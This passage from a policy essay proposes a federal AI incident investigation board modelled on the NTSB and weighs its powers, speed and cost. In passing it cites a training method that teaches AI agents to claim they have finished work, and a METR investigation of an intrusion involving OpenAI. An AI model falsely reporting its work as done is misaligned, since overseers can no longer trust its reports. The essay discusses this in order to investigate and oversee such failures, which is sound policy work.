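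The board couldn't fine a company or stop it from releasing a model, and a judge would have to enforce any subpoena the company resisted. It would interfere with developers much less than the MONITOR Act's licenses would. Others will still object that the board would have too much power, because it could demand a developer's most valuable information without suspecting a violation, and hackers would have a new target if it kept copies. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned Congress against smothering American innovation with burdensome rules. Engineers would also speak less freely to a board that could shut down their product. Congress should therefore keep the board's powers limited and give emergency powers, such as the shutdown orders in the July kill-switch bill, to someone else.

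The board could also be too slow. The NTSB often takes one to two years to finish a major investigation, and a developer may replace the model several times in that period. But the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations at any point. METR published its report on the Hugging Face intrusion about five weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, and an AI board could aim to publish its first account about as quickly.

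The full report would remain useful if it concentrated on causes that outlast a particular model version, such as a common training method that teaches agents to claim they have finished their work. That finding could apply to every developer's next model, whereas a finding that GPT-6 Astra misread one instruction might be obsolete within weeks.

Cost should not be a major obstacle. The NTSB spends roughly $140 million a year. A much smaller AI board, with 50 staff at $300,000 each including benefits and overheads, would cost $15 million a year. Computing would add about $4 million for ten investigations a year, if each needed as much as METR's work at OpenAI. The total, about $19 million, is less than a fifth of the annual sum in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Congress should also let the board pay its engineers above the normal federal scale.
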